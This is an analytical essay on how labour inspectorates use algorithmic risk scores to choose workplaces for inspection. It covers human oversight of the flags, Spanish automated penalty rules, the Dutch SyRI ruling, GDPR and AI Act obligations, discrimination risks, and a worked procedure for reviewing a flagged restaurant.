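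To support the second step, Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise the human decision-maker's discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. These documents show that governments rely on human oversight, but not that governments consider it sufficient. The European Commission's proposal for an AI law, for example, listed human oversight alongside other safeguards.

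The evidence for the third step is mainly examples. In the best known, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when deciding sentences. The court had concerns about the score's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, and that there is no reason to use one that changes none.

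The court clearly used human discretion to justify a tool it had doubts about. But Green's examples don't show that discretion changed the ruling, because they can't establish whether the court would otherwise have banned the score.

An inspectorate could also object that its choice is between a flawed model and the flawed methods it used before. If a model finds 84 violators in 100 visits where the old method found 74, it may be worth using even if inspectors catch none of its errors. Green doesn't reject this argument. He opposes both abandoning human oversight and banning all government algorithms. He wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm improves decisions and that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they use it. He and the inspectorate would then disagree about how much evidence an agency needs before it starts, since field evidence is hard to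 collect without using the system.

Green goes further, arguing that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That seems right when inspectors override flags because the scores are inaccurate. It is less convincing when inspectors know something that may not appear in any register for months, such as that a contractor has just reopened under a new name. A model can be useful and still need frequent correction of this kind. Green doubts that people can combine an algorithm's advice with such facts, because they tend to give more weight to what the algorithm emphasises. The call workers seem to have managed it, at least when scores were too low.

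The fourth step doesn't depend on the others, since leaders can shift blame onto their staff even if oversight works. Green gives the example of a man in Detroit whom police arrested solely because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

An inspectorate could similarly blame its inspectors for the system's mistakes. Suppose a roof collapses at a building site the system didn't flag, and the authority points out that inspectors were free to add sites to their list. If it had filled their whole year with flagged workplaces, they had no time to use that freedom. An authority can have human oversight without this kind of blame if it holds inspectors responsible for their own decisions and its leaders responsible for the model, the threshold and the number of visits. But inspectors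 are easier to blame, and this may be the part of Green's argument that inspectorates should worry about most.

### How a flag may change the visit

A visit is a fair test of a flag only if inspectors search flagged and unflagged workplaces equally hard. An inspector who expects undeclared workers may arrive at a busier time, check the storeroom and compare the rota with the payroll, while one who expects none may accept the owner's word and leave early.

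Suppose that 300 of 1,000 flagged workplaces have a violation, and so do 300 of 1,000 unflagged ones, which makes the flags worthless. If inspectors find 90% of violations when they expect one and 60% when they don't, they will record 270 violators in the first group and 180 in the second. The flags will appear to raise the hit rate from 18% to 27%, and a model trained on these results will learn to flag the same kinds of workplaces.

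The extra 90 violators are real, and their workers benefit from the more thorough search. But the authority credits the model for the inspectors' work, and workers at unflagged workplaces get a worse inspection. A flag may also narrow the search. In experiments that Green cites, people who saw a risk assessment gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. An inspector with a flag for undeclared work might similarly check everyone's contract and overlook an unguarded meat slicer.

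Inspectors' expectations could also distort the results of random inspections. In the earlier example, 250 random visits to low-ranked employers gave an estimate of 8,500 missed cases. If inspectors knew that these employers had low scores and found only two thirds of the violators, the estimate would drop to about 5,700, and the authority would underestimate how many violators its model missed.

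In the child-welfare study, among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score should have been higher, but to only 15% of the others. If the displayed score had determined what the social workers found, the two shares should have been similar. But the call workers, who saw the score, had already selected which families to investigate. Unless the social workers who visited also knew the score, we can't tell from their findings whether a high score makes people search harder.

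The Norwegian checklist trial doesn't measure the effect of telling inspectors about a flag either, because inspectors knew which kind of list they had. To measure it, an authority would need to send inspectors to similar workplaces and tell only a randomly chosen group of inspectors whether the workplace had a flag.

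## What may an authority do on the strength of a flag?

An authority can use a flag to put a workplace on a planning list, send a warning letter or send an inspector. It can't impose a penalty on the basis of a flag alone, because a penalty requires proof that the employer broke a particular rule, and a risk score only estimates how likely that is. Spain has rules or established practice for each of these steps. It also allows a computer to propose a penalty without a visit, although its labour inspectorate had not used that power by early 2026.

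### A place on the planning list

Spain's inspectorate looks for suspicious employers with its *Herramienta de Lucha contra el Fraude* (anti-fraud tool). *Reglamento de inteligencia artificial e intervención pública en las relaciones laborales* (Goerlich Peset, 2024) describes it as a set of applications that mine data to find where inspectors should concentrate. *La permanente difícil misión de la Inspección de Trabajo y Seguridad Social* (Parra Gutiérrez, 2026), written by an inspector, says it identifies fraud in temporary and part-time contracts and in the relief from social security contributions that firms received during the pandemic. Neither text explains how much of the tool is machine learning and how much is fixed rules.

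The tool can cover far more employers than inspectors can visit. In October 2022 the inspectorate announced that it would check every employment contract from 2023, according to a briefing by the law firm ECIJA, *La Inspección de Trabajo utilizará el "big data" para investigar posibles fraudes* (2022). Such a check compares records and doesn't commit anyone to a visit.

Spanish administrative law sets few conditions for using software to select workplaces for inspection. An authority that fully automates an official act must first name the bodies responsible for the program's design, supervision and quality control, and the body to be held responsible if someone appeals. But this rule applies only when no public employee is directly involved in the act, so Goerlich Peset concludes that it doesn't cover planning tools. He has little concern about a lack of human oversight at this stage, since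 people carry out the inspections that follow.

Making the list can be unlawful even if nobody acts on it, because it involves linking data about people. This is why a Dutch court stopped SyRI (System Risk Indication) in February 2020. The law behind SyRI allowed municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the labour inspectorate to combine up to 17 categories of data, including employment, fines, housing, debts and benefits. They were looking for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law.

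A central bureau replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names of those who matched. The labour inspectorate analysed these cases and decided which should become risk reports. A report meant that a person or company was worth investigating. It could stay in a register for up to two years, and the authorities didn't have to tell the person about it.

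The District Court of The Hague found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system worked or whether it avoided discrimination. Discrimination was a particular concern because the authorities had used SyRI in deprived neighbourhoods. The court held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life even though it imposed no penalty. The government did not appeal.

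The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under data protection law, and it could not establish whether SyRI used machine learning. It also did not find that SyRI had actually discriminated against anyone. The court might therefore have upheld a more transparent law with tighter limits on the data.

An inspectorate that ranks companies by industry, size and past violations intrudes much less on private life than SyRI did. But payroll records are also data about workers, and the more of them an authority links, the stronger its reasons and safeguards need to be. The SyRI judgment comes from a Dutch trial court, so courts elsewhere can follow it but don't have to.

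### A warning letter

In 2018 Spain's inspectorate began sending letters to large numbers of employers whose temporary or part-time contracts looked irregular in the data. In such a letter, the authority asks the employer to check the contracts and correct any that break the law. It makes no finding and imposes no penalty, so it needs only a reasonable basis for writing, and a computer can select the recipients.

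An employer who ignores a letter ordering them to produce documents or come to the inspectorate's office can be fined for obstruction, even if the original suspicion was wrong. A sensible authority would have an official check the case before sending such a letter.

The labour ministry has credited its letter campaigns with turning many thousands of temporary contracts into permanent ones. But employers convert some contracts every year without a letter, and a labour reform at the end of 2021 restricted temporary contracts while the inspectorate was checking them. To measure the letters' effect, the inspectorate could withhold them from a random tenth of the flagged employers and compare the share of contracts each group converted.

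False alarms also burden employers here. If 7,000 of 10,000 letters go to employers who have done nothing wrong, and each employer or a paid adviser spends two hours checking contracts, that adds up to 14,000 hours of work. This may be acceptable if the other 3,000 employers correct real violations, but some lawful employers may also change contracts they were entitled to keep, to avoid trouble. A letter that states which contracts looked irregular, and why, would reduce both problems.

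### A visit

Convention No. 81 lets inspectors enter workplaces without prior suspicion, so a flag doesn't have to meet any standard of proof before it leads to a visit. But when the workplace is also someone's home, as it often is for domestic workers, Spanish inspectors need the resident's consent or a court's authorisation. A judge is unlikely to be persuaded by a high score for the neighbourhood and will want information about that household.

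American employers can refuse entry to any workplace until OSHA gets a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the agency can get one without evidence of a violation at that business if it shows that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A machine-learning ranking might qualify, but the agency would have to explain to a judge how the model selected the business. A selection based on injury rates is easier to explain than one made by a model with 200 decision trees.

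During the visit, the inspector has to find evidence of the violation itself, because the risk score that prompted the visit isn't evidence. Spanish inspectors can examine paper and computer records and take copies. Workers also commonly offer to show them WhatsApp messages from the employer, which are evidence if, for example, they tell a waiter to hide in the storeroom. Díaz Rodríguez (2026) argues in *El mundo digital y la Inspección de Trabajo* that workers may share such messages, because the constitutional secrecy of communications protects people against interception by outsiders, not against disclosure by a participant in the conversation.

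### A penalty proposed without a visit

In 2021 Spain created a procedure in which a computer can start a penalty case. The rules are in BOE's *Real Decreto 688/2021, de 3 de agosto* (2021), published in the official gazette, and took effect on 1 January 2022. They work as follows:

1. The inspectorate's director publishes a decision that specifies which cases the system will handle and which bodies are responsible for it. The director then orders each batch of checks and sets the criteria.
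2. The system compares the inspectorate's data with those of other public bodies and generates an infringement report. The report must set out the facts and how the system checked them, and must disclose that it is automated.
3. The inspectorate notifies the employer within ten working days. The employer then has 15 working days to object or to pay.
4. An employer who pays within that time gets 40% off, but admits responsibility and gives up any administrative appeal.
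5. If the employer does neither, the report becomes the proposed decision.
6. If the employer objects that the facts were different, that the report doesn't describe them adequately or that it was impossible to mount a defence, a member of the inspection staff must examine the case.

An inspector therefore looks at the case only if the employer objects on one of these grounds. A separate authority makes the final decision and must give reasons, but the decree doesn't require anyone to check the underlying records again if the employer doesn't object.

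The procedure is meant for violations that the records alone can prove, such as a missing declaration. A model's estimate that a restaurant has an 80% chance of employing unregistered staff would not meet the requirement to set out the facts. If the authority in the invented country described earlier proposed penalties for its 5,000 highest-ranked employers, 3,500 of them would have no serious violation. Data matching should produce far fewer false alarms, but records can be wrong. If 2% of 5,000 automated reports were mistaken, 100 employers would have to defend themselves against a false report.

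The discount for early payment makes some of those errors hard to detect. Suppose an innocent employer receives a proposed fine of €1,000. Paying at once costs €600. Objecting costs €300 in advice, plus the full fine if the objection fails. An employer who cares only about money should object only if the chance of success is above 70%. For a fine of €10,000, with the same percentage discount and cost of advice, the threshold is 43%. Innocent employers are therefore more likely to pay smaller fines, and the records will then contain admissions of violations that never happened. The same discount applies in ordinary cases, but only after an inspector has examined the evidence.

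Nobody knows how often this would happen. Goerlich Peset wrote in 2024 that, as far as he knew, the inspectorate had not yet launched the automated reports. Díaz Rodríguez found that they were still not in operation in 2026 and doubted that they ever would be. There are therefore no results to evaluate, and no employer has been able to challenge an automated report in court.

Díaz Rodríguez criticises the decree for referring to "facts" that the system has checked, when a computer checks only data and infers the facts from them. The distinction matters because Spanish law presumes that facts an inspector has observed are true, which leaves the employer to disprove them. It is unclear whether the same presumption would apply to facts that a program has inferred.

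Díaz Rodríguez also objects that the procedure presumes fault from the start, even though the decree lets the employer explain afterwards. Spanish law allows an authority to punish an employer only for acting deliberately or carelessly, and someone has to consider the circumstances to decide that. An employer might, for example, have missed a deadline because the government's website was down. Díaz Rodríguez contrasts the procedure with German law, which permits a fully automated administrative decision only if legislation allows it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement.

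He also suggests that the law could relax the requirement of fault for overwhelmingly objective violations, such as letting someone start work before registering them. But this violation is poorly suited to a penalty without a visit. As he explains elsewhere in the article, unregistered workers don't appear in the social security data, so an inspector usually has to go and find them.

Parra Gutiérrez is more favourable. He considers the legal basis adequate and expects automated checks to be efficient, mainly for formal duties. Automating these checks could free inspectors for harder cases. But employers who file a form late could then get automatic fines while those who file nothing go unnoticed. The system's value would depend on how the inspectorate used the time saved.

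Spain's social security treasury already automates some decisions, including demands for unpaid contributions. The inspectors' union has complained to ministers about the treasury's growing powers to investigate employers, which overlap with the inspectorate's. The inspectorate may automate more, since its strategic plan for 2025–2027 (BOE, 2025) includes at least one AI project, which Díaz Rodríguez thinks is likely to involve automating procedures.

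### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception allows such decisions if a law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's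 argument, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part of the decision.

A labour inspectorate could fall under the ruling if, for example, a tax authority scored self-employed builders and the inspectorate acted on almost every high score. Having an inspector approve the list would make little difference if the inspector never removed anyone. But the decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. A place on a list or an advisory letter probably doesn't have one. It is less clear whether an ordinary visit does, since the owner must let the inspector in, but every employer already has that duty. A fine clearly has such an effect, so an automated penalty would need a law with suitable safeguards. No court has decided whether the right to object under the Spanish decree is a sufficient safeguard.

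These rights belong to natural persons. If the inspectorate automatically fines two restaurants with three workers each, one run by a sole trader and the other owned by a limited company, only the sole trader can rely on Article 22. Workers at both restaurants have data protection rights over their payroll data, but they can't use Article 22 to challenge a fine on their employer.

Goerlich Peset finds it hard to accept that the same authority should have different duties depending on the legal form of the business. He argues that Spain's constitution fills much of the gap, because companies also have the right to defend themselves, to be heard, to be given reasons and to appeal. But these guarantees apply to penalties, and do little to help a company find out why it was on a planning list.

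### Is choosing workplaces "high-risk" under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows high-risk AI systems but applies its main duties to them. These include risk management, controls on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and, for public authorities, registration in an EU database. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

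For the act to apply, a system must first count as AI. The act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover Greece's hand-weighted warning signs. It does cover a model that learns from past inspections, and the use of that model for planning. Goerlich Peset thinks even mass letters to employers might be covered if an AI system selects the recipients.

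Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and choosing workplaces for inspection isn't among them. Its section on employment covers tools that employers use to hire and manage workers. The section on law enforcement covers certain assessments of individuals, such as estimating their risk of offending or profiling them during criminal investigations. The act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, so Goerlich Peset concludes that administrative penalties for breaches of labour law fall outside that definition.

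Some inspectorates also investigate crimes, which complicates how the act classifies their systems. Hiding employees from the authorities is a criminal offence in France, for example, and forced labour is a crime throughout the EU. Recital 59, part of the act's explanatory introduction, excludes from the law enforcement category systems that tax and customs authorities use specifically for administrative proceedings, but it doesn't mention labour inspectorates. A lawyer for a flagged builder could argue that the legislators would have named inspectorates if they had meant to exclude their systems too. The inspectorate could answer that the recital merely illustrates the definition, and that a purely administrative check was never law enforcement. This answer seems stronger for administrative checks, but it doesn't work when the same score also helps to open criminal cases.

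Article 6(3) provides a way out for some systems that Annex III does cover. A system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. A planning list looks like a good example. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles natural persons, which includes using their data to predict their reliability or behaviour. The likely results differ by use:

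| What the model does | Probably high-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks companies for safety visits | No | Annex III doesn't list this use |
| Ranks sole traders for administrative checks on contracts | No, but open to dispute | It profiles people, though not in order to find crimes |
| Ranks sole traders as suspects in criminal cases | Yes | It profiles people in the course of detecting crimes |
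| Selects people whose unemployment benefit the authority may stop or reclaim | Yes | Annex III covers decisions on public benefits |

The last row matters in Spain because the inspectorate also looks for people who work while drawing benefits. According to Goerlich Peset, the high-risk rules would cover predictive tools for this purpose even if an official makes the decision. The inspectorate might therefore have to register the model used to find these workers but not the one used to find their employers.

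Since February 2025, the act has also banned using only a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover ranking companies by business records, but an inspectorate that scored individual owners for criminal exploitation would need objective facts connected to a crime.

### Small firms and businesses run by migrants

A visit of the same length burdens a small firm more than a large one. An inspection that takes half a day of management time barely affects a company with a personnel department, but a café owner may have to close the kitchen. In January 2025, more than 90% of Spain's 3.3 million firms had five employees or fewer, and over half had none, according to official figures cited by Parra Gutiérrez.

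There may be good reasons for a model to flag small firms. Parra Gutiérrez argues that firms that depend heavily on labour and have little money are the most tempted to cut wages, rest periods or safety measures. Removing small firms from the list would abandon their workers. The authority can reduce the burden on these firms in other ways, for example by asking only for documents it doesn't already hold and by advising them before fining them for minor faults.

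A model may wrongly flag migrant-run businesses more often than others even if the authority deletes nationality from the data, because the type of restaurant, the district, the age of the business and the surnames on the payroll can reveal where people come from. Suppose a city has 2,000 small firms run by migrants and 8,000 others, and a tenth of each group breaks the law. If the model wrongly flags 30% of the compliant migrant-run firms and 10% of the other compliant firms, it produces 540 false alarms for migrant-run firms and 720 for the others. Migrants run 20% of the compliant firms but receive 43% of the false alarms.

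Such a difference doesn't prove that the model is biased. If one group broke the law more often, even an accurate model would usually flag more of its compliant members, because they share many features with the violators. The authority should also compare precision. If inspectors search both groups of flagged firms equally thoroughly, but find violations at 30% of those run by others and only 15% of those run by migrants, the model overestimates the risk in migrant-run firms. The authority also needs to make random visits, because past inspections may have created the difference through a feedback loop.

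Using nationality directly is much harder to defend. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million, partly because a model that selected childcare benefit applications for checks used the applicants' nationality. Criteria that look neutral can also discriminate indirectly if they disadvantage an ethnic group and the authority can't show that they are necessary for a legitimate aim. Under Spain's 2022 equal treatment law, public authorities must promote algorithms that take account of bias, but only "where technically feasible", which makes the duty easy for a reluctant authority to avoid.

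Reducing the number of flags isn't always fairer to migrants. Many employees of migrant-run firms are migrants themselves, and fewer visits may leave them unpaid or in danger. An authority would miss this if it considered only the burden on owners or only the number of violations it finds.

### Workers without permission to work

For an undocumented worker, a correct flag can do more harm than a false alarm. An inspector who finds the worker may end the job and bring the worker to the attention of the immigration authorities, while one who finds nobody leaves the worker in a bad job.

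This is a foreseeable result of searching for undeclared work. EU law requires states to base their inspections for illegal employment mainly on a risk assessment and to identify the sectors where it is concentrated. Spain's inspectorate carried out almost 280,000 checks on undeclared work in 2024 and uncovered more than 92,000 jobs, according to Parra Gutiérrez. It also found 12,816 foreigners working without authorisation. These are totals for the whole inspectorate, so they don't show how many cases the anti-fraud tool found.

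These workers can claim unpaid wages under both EU and Spanish law even if they had no right to work. But a worker who fears deportation may not stay to make the claim, and colleagues who see what happened are less likely to complain next time. The inspectorate would then lose some of its best information about the worst employers.

Parra Gutiérrez defends the inspectorate's close cooperation with the police under a 2023 agreement. He cites a recent joint operation in the provinces of Albacete and Cuenca that freed 300 presumed victims of trafficking. Inspectors could hardly have done that safely alone. The case for bringing police to an ordinary restaurant with a high risk score for missing contracts is much weaker.

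An authority can separate the two situations by requiring a specific reason, such as a report of threats or confiscated passports, before police join a visit. It can also keep risk scores out of immigration databases and record how many workers received their unpaid wages. A list that leads to many immigration cases but hardly any back pay does little to protect workers.

### Publishing the criteria without helping people evade them

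Employers and workers can't challenge a ranking they know nothing about, but an employer who knows exactly how it works may be able to avoid being selected. The Dutch government kept SyRI's model secret to prevent this kind of avoidance, and lost in court because the court had no other way to check the system.

Publishing the criteria for flags risks helping employers evade inspection when they can avoid a flag by changing only their paperwork. If the system flags restaurants with many part-time contracts, for example, an owner might declare one full-time waiter and leave two others off the books. Other criteria carry less risk. A restaurant can't easily change its industry or district, and if it avoids a flag by registering its cook, the authority has achieved what it wanted.

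The authority can publish the model's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, its hit rates and the results of tests for discrimination, while keeping the exact weights and thresholds confidential. Independent auditors can examine the confidential weights and thresholds, but other outside experts can't reproduce the ranking without them and have to rely on the auditors.

Spanish law requires much less. As Goerlich Peset notes, a 1992 law required authorities to publish the characteristics of programs they used to exercise their powers, but since 2007 the duty has mostly been to name the bodies responsible. This duty applies only to fully automated acts. If inspection planning isn't high-risk under the AI Act, the inspectorate won't have to enter the system in the EU database either.

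In September 2025, however, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity. BOSCO applies eligibility rules that are already public, so revealing its code gives people little opportunity to cheat. An inspectorate would have a better argument for withholding its thresholds, but the ruling makes it harder to withhold everything.

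A sole trader subject to an automated decision can also ask for an explanation under the GDPR. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the explanation must describe in understandable terms how the system used the person's data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. National laws may restrict this right to protect inspections if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A restriction usually meets that test before an unannounced visit. Afterwards, the inspector can often explain the flag without revealing sensitive information. If the flag came from a wrong entry in a register, the employer may be the only person who can correct it.

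## How should an inspector review a flag?

A reviewer can send an inspector to a flagged workplace, gather more information from the office first, or leave the workplace alone. Researchers have studied parts of the six-step procedure below in other occupations, but none of the evidence comes from labour inspectors reviewing risk flags.

Much of the recent advice on such reviews comes from data protection authorities. One is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how human oversight tends to fail, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns that analysis into questions an institution can ask itself. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a draft guide for comment, *Meaningful Human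 Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and released its final guidance that July. These authorities write mainly about decisions on individuals, such as refusing a benefit, so an inspectorate has to adapt their advice to flags that only lead to a visit.

| Step | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Note a first judgement before seeing the score | People tend to stay close to the first answer they see | Some support from medicine |
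| 2. Read the main reasons for the flag and the date of each figure | They tell the reviewer what to check | Experiments with mixed results |
| 3. Check that the records are correct and belong to this workplace | Wrong data produce wrong flags | Indirect, from child-welfare workers who caught many wrong scores |
| 4. Look for evidence against the flag | People often stop looking once they accept a computer's answer | Research supports the reason, but the step itself is only reasoned |
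| 5. Choose a visit, a desk check or no action | Some doubts are cheaper to settle from the office | Only reasoned |
| 6. Record the choice and the reason | Nobody can measure or correct a review that left no record | Only reasoned |

### A restaurant with a low payroll

Suppose a system flags a restaurant for undeclared work. Last year the restaurant paid €120,000 in wages on a turnover of €900,000, or 13%, while similar restaurants pay about 30%. Its risk score is 0.35, just above the threshold of 0.3.

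The reviewer first sees the file without the score or the reasons for it. The restaurant has 60 seats and four registered full-time employees, and it is open 11 hours a day, seven days a week. The reviewer writes that four people seem too few for those hours and that a visit is probably worthwhile.

Writing this down first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first piece of information one receives. EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the radiologists' accuracy, regardless of their experience. The experiment shows that the problem exists, but not that judging first solves it. According to EDPS, doctors in some AI-assisted radiology are encouraged to judge an image before they see the system's answer, which can reduce automation bias. Judging first may help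 less in inspection, because a file contains much less information than the workplace itself.

Hiding the score achieves little if the reviewer knows that every file has a flag. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of risk selection by Dutch public bodies, quotes an official whose organisation does this for another reason. The official says that staff who see only violators start to think that people are inclined to break the rules.

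An inspectorate could add 200 unflagged workplaces to every 1,000 flagged ones without telling reviewers which are which. Five files in six would be flagged, so reviewers could often guess correctly. Reviewing would take a fifth more time, but reviewers might also notice violators that the system missed. An authority that doesn't have time to do this for every file could do it for a random share.

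In the second step, the reviewer opens the score and the reasons. The main reason is the low payroll. The turnover and payroll figures are for the last calendar year, which ended nine months ago, so the owner may have hired people since. The reviewer checks the current register and finds the same four employees.

The third step is to check whether the figures are right and belong to this restaurant. The reviewer compares the company number and address, looks for a missing digit in the payroll, and checks whether the turnover includes another branch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives examples of errors that a person would spot easily. An algorithm might treat a huge sum as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the address is protected.

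In the fourth step, the reviewer assumes that the flag is wrong and looks for a lawful explanation. EDPS cites aviation research in which people who had accepted a computer's solution tended to ignore contrary information or not look for it. Time pressure made this worse. Asking every reviewer to write down at least one lawful explanation might help, though it could become a formality.

The restaurant must have at least two people in the kitchen and two serving whenever it is open. It opens 77 hours a week, which makes 308 hours of work. Four employees on 40-hour weeks provide 160 hours, and the owner might work another 60. That leaves about 88 hours a week unexplained, equal to more than two full-time jobs.

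In one version of the story, the reviewer searches for other companies with the same owner and finds one that employs five waiters for €150,000 a year. Together, the two companies pay their nine employees €270,000, or 30% of turnover, and nine people can easily cover the opening hours. The reviewer checks that the second company doesn't run another restaurant where the waiters might be working instead.

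The reviewer then chooses no action, even though the first judgement was to visit, and records that the owner employs the waiters through a second company. The restaurant could still have an unregistered dishwasher, but the reviewer no longer has any particular reason to suspect it. The reviewer also asks the data team to link the two companies, because otherwise the system will flag the restaurant again next year.

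In the other version, the 88 hours remain unexplained. There is no second company and no record of agency staff, and the restaurant has no takeaway sales that might explain a high turnover with few employees.

As a desk check, the reviewer could ask the owner for the staff rota. That would make sense if the suspected problem were a missing contract, but here it would warn the owner, who could tell unregistered workers to stay at home. The reviewer therefore chooses an unannounced visit on a Friday evening. The inspector finds two unregistered cooks, identifies everyone at work and asks how long they have worked there.

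The decision to visit would have been reasonable even if the inspector had found everything in order, because the reviewer had looked for an innocent explanation and found none.

The reviewer should probably tell the inspector about the missing hours but not the score. The hours help the inspector choose when to visit and whom to ask, while the score may affect only how hard the inspector looks.

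### What an explanation can and cannot show

The restaurant has the same score in both versions, and the system lists the same reasons for it. Those reasons show only which information affected the score, so the reviewer can't use them to tell which version is true.

Norway's welfare agency, NAV (2022), worked with the national data protection authority on explanations for a model that predicts how long someone will remain on sick leave. They did this in a regulatory sandbox, a project in which the regulator advises on a new system. By week 17 of an absence, NAV has to decide whether to call a meeting with the person, the employer and the doctor. The prediction is meant to help NAV's advisers avoid unnecessary meetings.

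In an early design, the adviser's screen gives three factors that suggest a longer absence and three that suggest a shorter one. It also shows whether the employer and the person on sick leave think a meeting is needed. NAV concluded that it couldn't show a busy adviser how 100 variables had contributed to a prediction, so it would have to group them and choose the most important.

A similar screen for the restaurant might show the low payroll, the long opening hours and a recent change of owner as reasons for suspicion, and a good compliance record, low staff turnover and no complaints as reasons against it. This is more useful than showing the low payroll alone, because the reviewer also sees some points against the flag.

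But the three factors on each side are only the strongest ones in the data. The second company isn't among them because it isn't in the data. The list also doesn't show whether the payroll figure is right, or whether a low payroll is a reliable sign of undeclared work in this kind of restaurant.

NAV planned to combine such case-level explanations with a general account of how the model works and how advisers should use it. It could warn reviewers, for example, that the system does not link companies with the same owner. For inspectors, the explanation should arguably also show how often the reason for a flag has proved right in past inspections. If inspectors visited 200 restaurants mainly because of a low payroll and found undeclared work in 50, the reviewer would learn that this reason was right at a quarter of the restaurants visited.

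Findings on whether explanations help are mixed. EDPS cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, but also work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations sometimes increased reliance on the system. It also describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with a model's help. When the model was wrong and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, they chose significantly worse treatments.

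These results support giving reviewers reasons that they can check. A reviewer can check "payroll is 13% of turnover" against two registers, while "the business profile resembles earlier violators" only makes the score sound better founded. However, NAV warns that standardised explanations may give advisers little guidance over time, and reviewers who see even a good reason, such as "low payroll", on hundreds of files will probably stop thinking about it.

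NAV's project discussed the risk that advisers might follow every recommendation, which the report calls *snikautomatisering* (automation by stealth), and the opposite risk that they might distrust the model and ignore it. NAV hoped that training and explanations would reduce both risks, but the report describes a plan and doesn't test whether they did. The project also found it doubtful that the law allowed NAV to use personal data to develop the model.

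How the screen presents the score also matters. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a red score can suggest fraud where there is none, and that a number such as 0.5 means little without context. A neutral screen could show that inspectors found undeclared work at about 35 of every 100 restaurants they visited that had a similar score, if this is true.

### How to measure the review

Suppose a system produces 1,000 flags, 300 of them right. Reviewers drop 350 false flags and 30 correct ones:

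| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for a visit | 270 | 350 | 620 |
| Dropped | 30 | 350 | 380 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The review raises precision from 30% to 44% and keeps 90% of the correct flags. If the reviewers had dropped 380 flags at random, they would have lost about 114 correct ones, and precision would have stayed at 30%.

The authority could also have saved 380 visits without a review, by visiting only the 620 flagged workplaces with the highest scores. Suppose 35% of those have a violation. Inspectors would then find 217 violators, 53 fewer than with the review, so the review accounts for only part of the difference between 44% and 30%.

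At an hour per flag, the review takes 1,000 hours, the same as 50 visits of 20 hours each. If inspectors spent that time visiting 50 more workplaces from the lower-scoring 380 instead, they would find around 11 violators. The review is the better use of their time here, and would remain so until each file took about five hours to review.

In practice, the authority knows only the top row of the table, because nobody visits the workplaces that reviewers dropped. To estimate how many of those were violators, it could visit a random 50 of the 380. Inspectors would find about four violators on average, and multiplying by 380/50 gives the correct total of about 30.

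However, the result of any one sample could be far from the average. In about 19 out of 20 samples, inspectors would find between one and seven violators, which gives an estimate of between 8 and 53. The reviewers would seem excellent if the estimate were 8, but would seem to have dropped a sixth of the correct flags if it were 53. Visiting 150 of the dropped workplaces would narrow the range to between about 17 and 43, but would use 40% of the visits that the review saved. It may be better to make 50 visits a year and combine the results of several years, as long as the model and the reviewers' instructions haven't changed much.

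The sample also has to be random. If a supervisor picks the 50 dropped cases that look most suspicious, the share with violations is a poor estimate of the share among the other 330. And inspectors shouldn't know that a reviewer dropped the case, or they may search less thoroughly.

An inspectorate can test reviewers more cheaply by planting errors in files. Airport security screeners sometimes see fictional weapons on their X-ray screens and find out at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated systems, provided that the tests don't harm their performance or affect anyone outside. An inspectorate could put another company's payroll in a restaurant's file, see whether the reviewer notices, and remove the file before anyone visits the restaurant.

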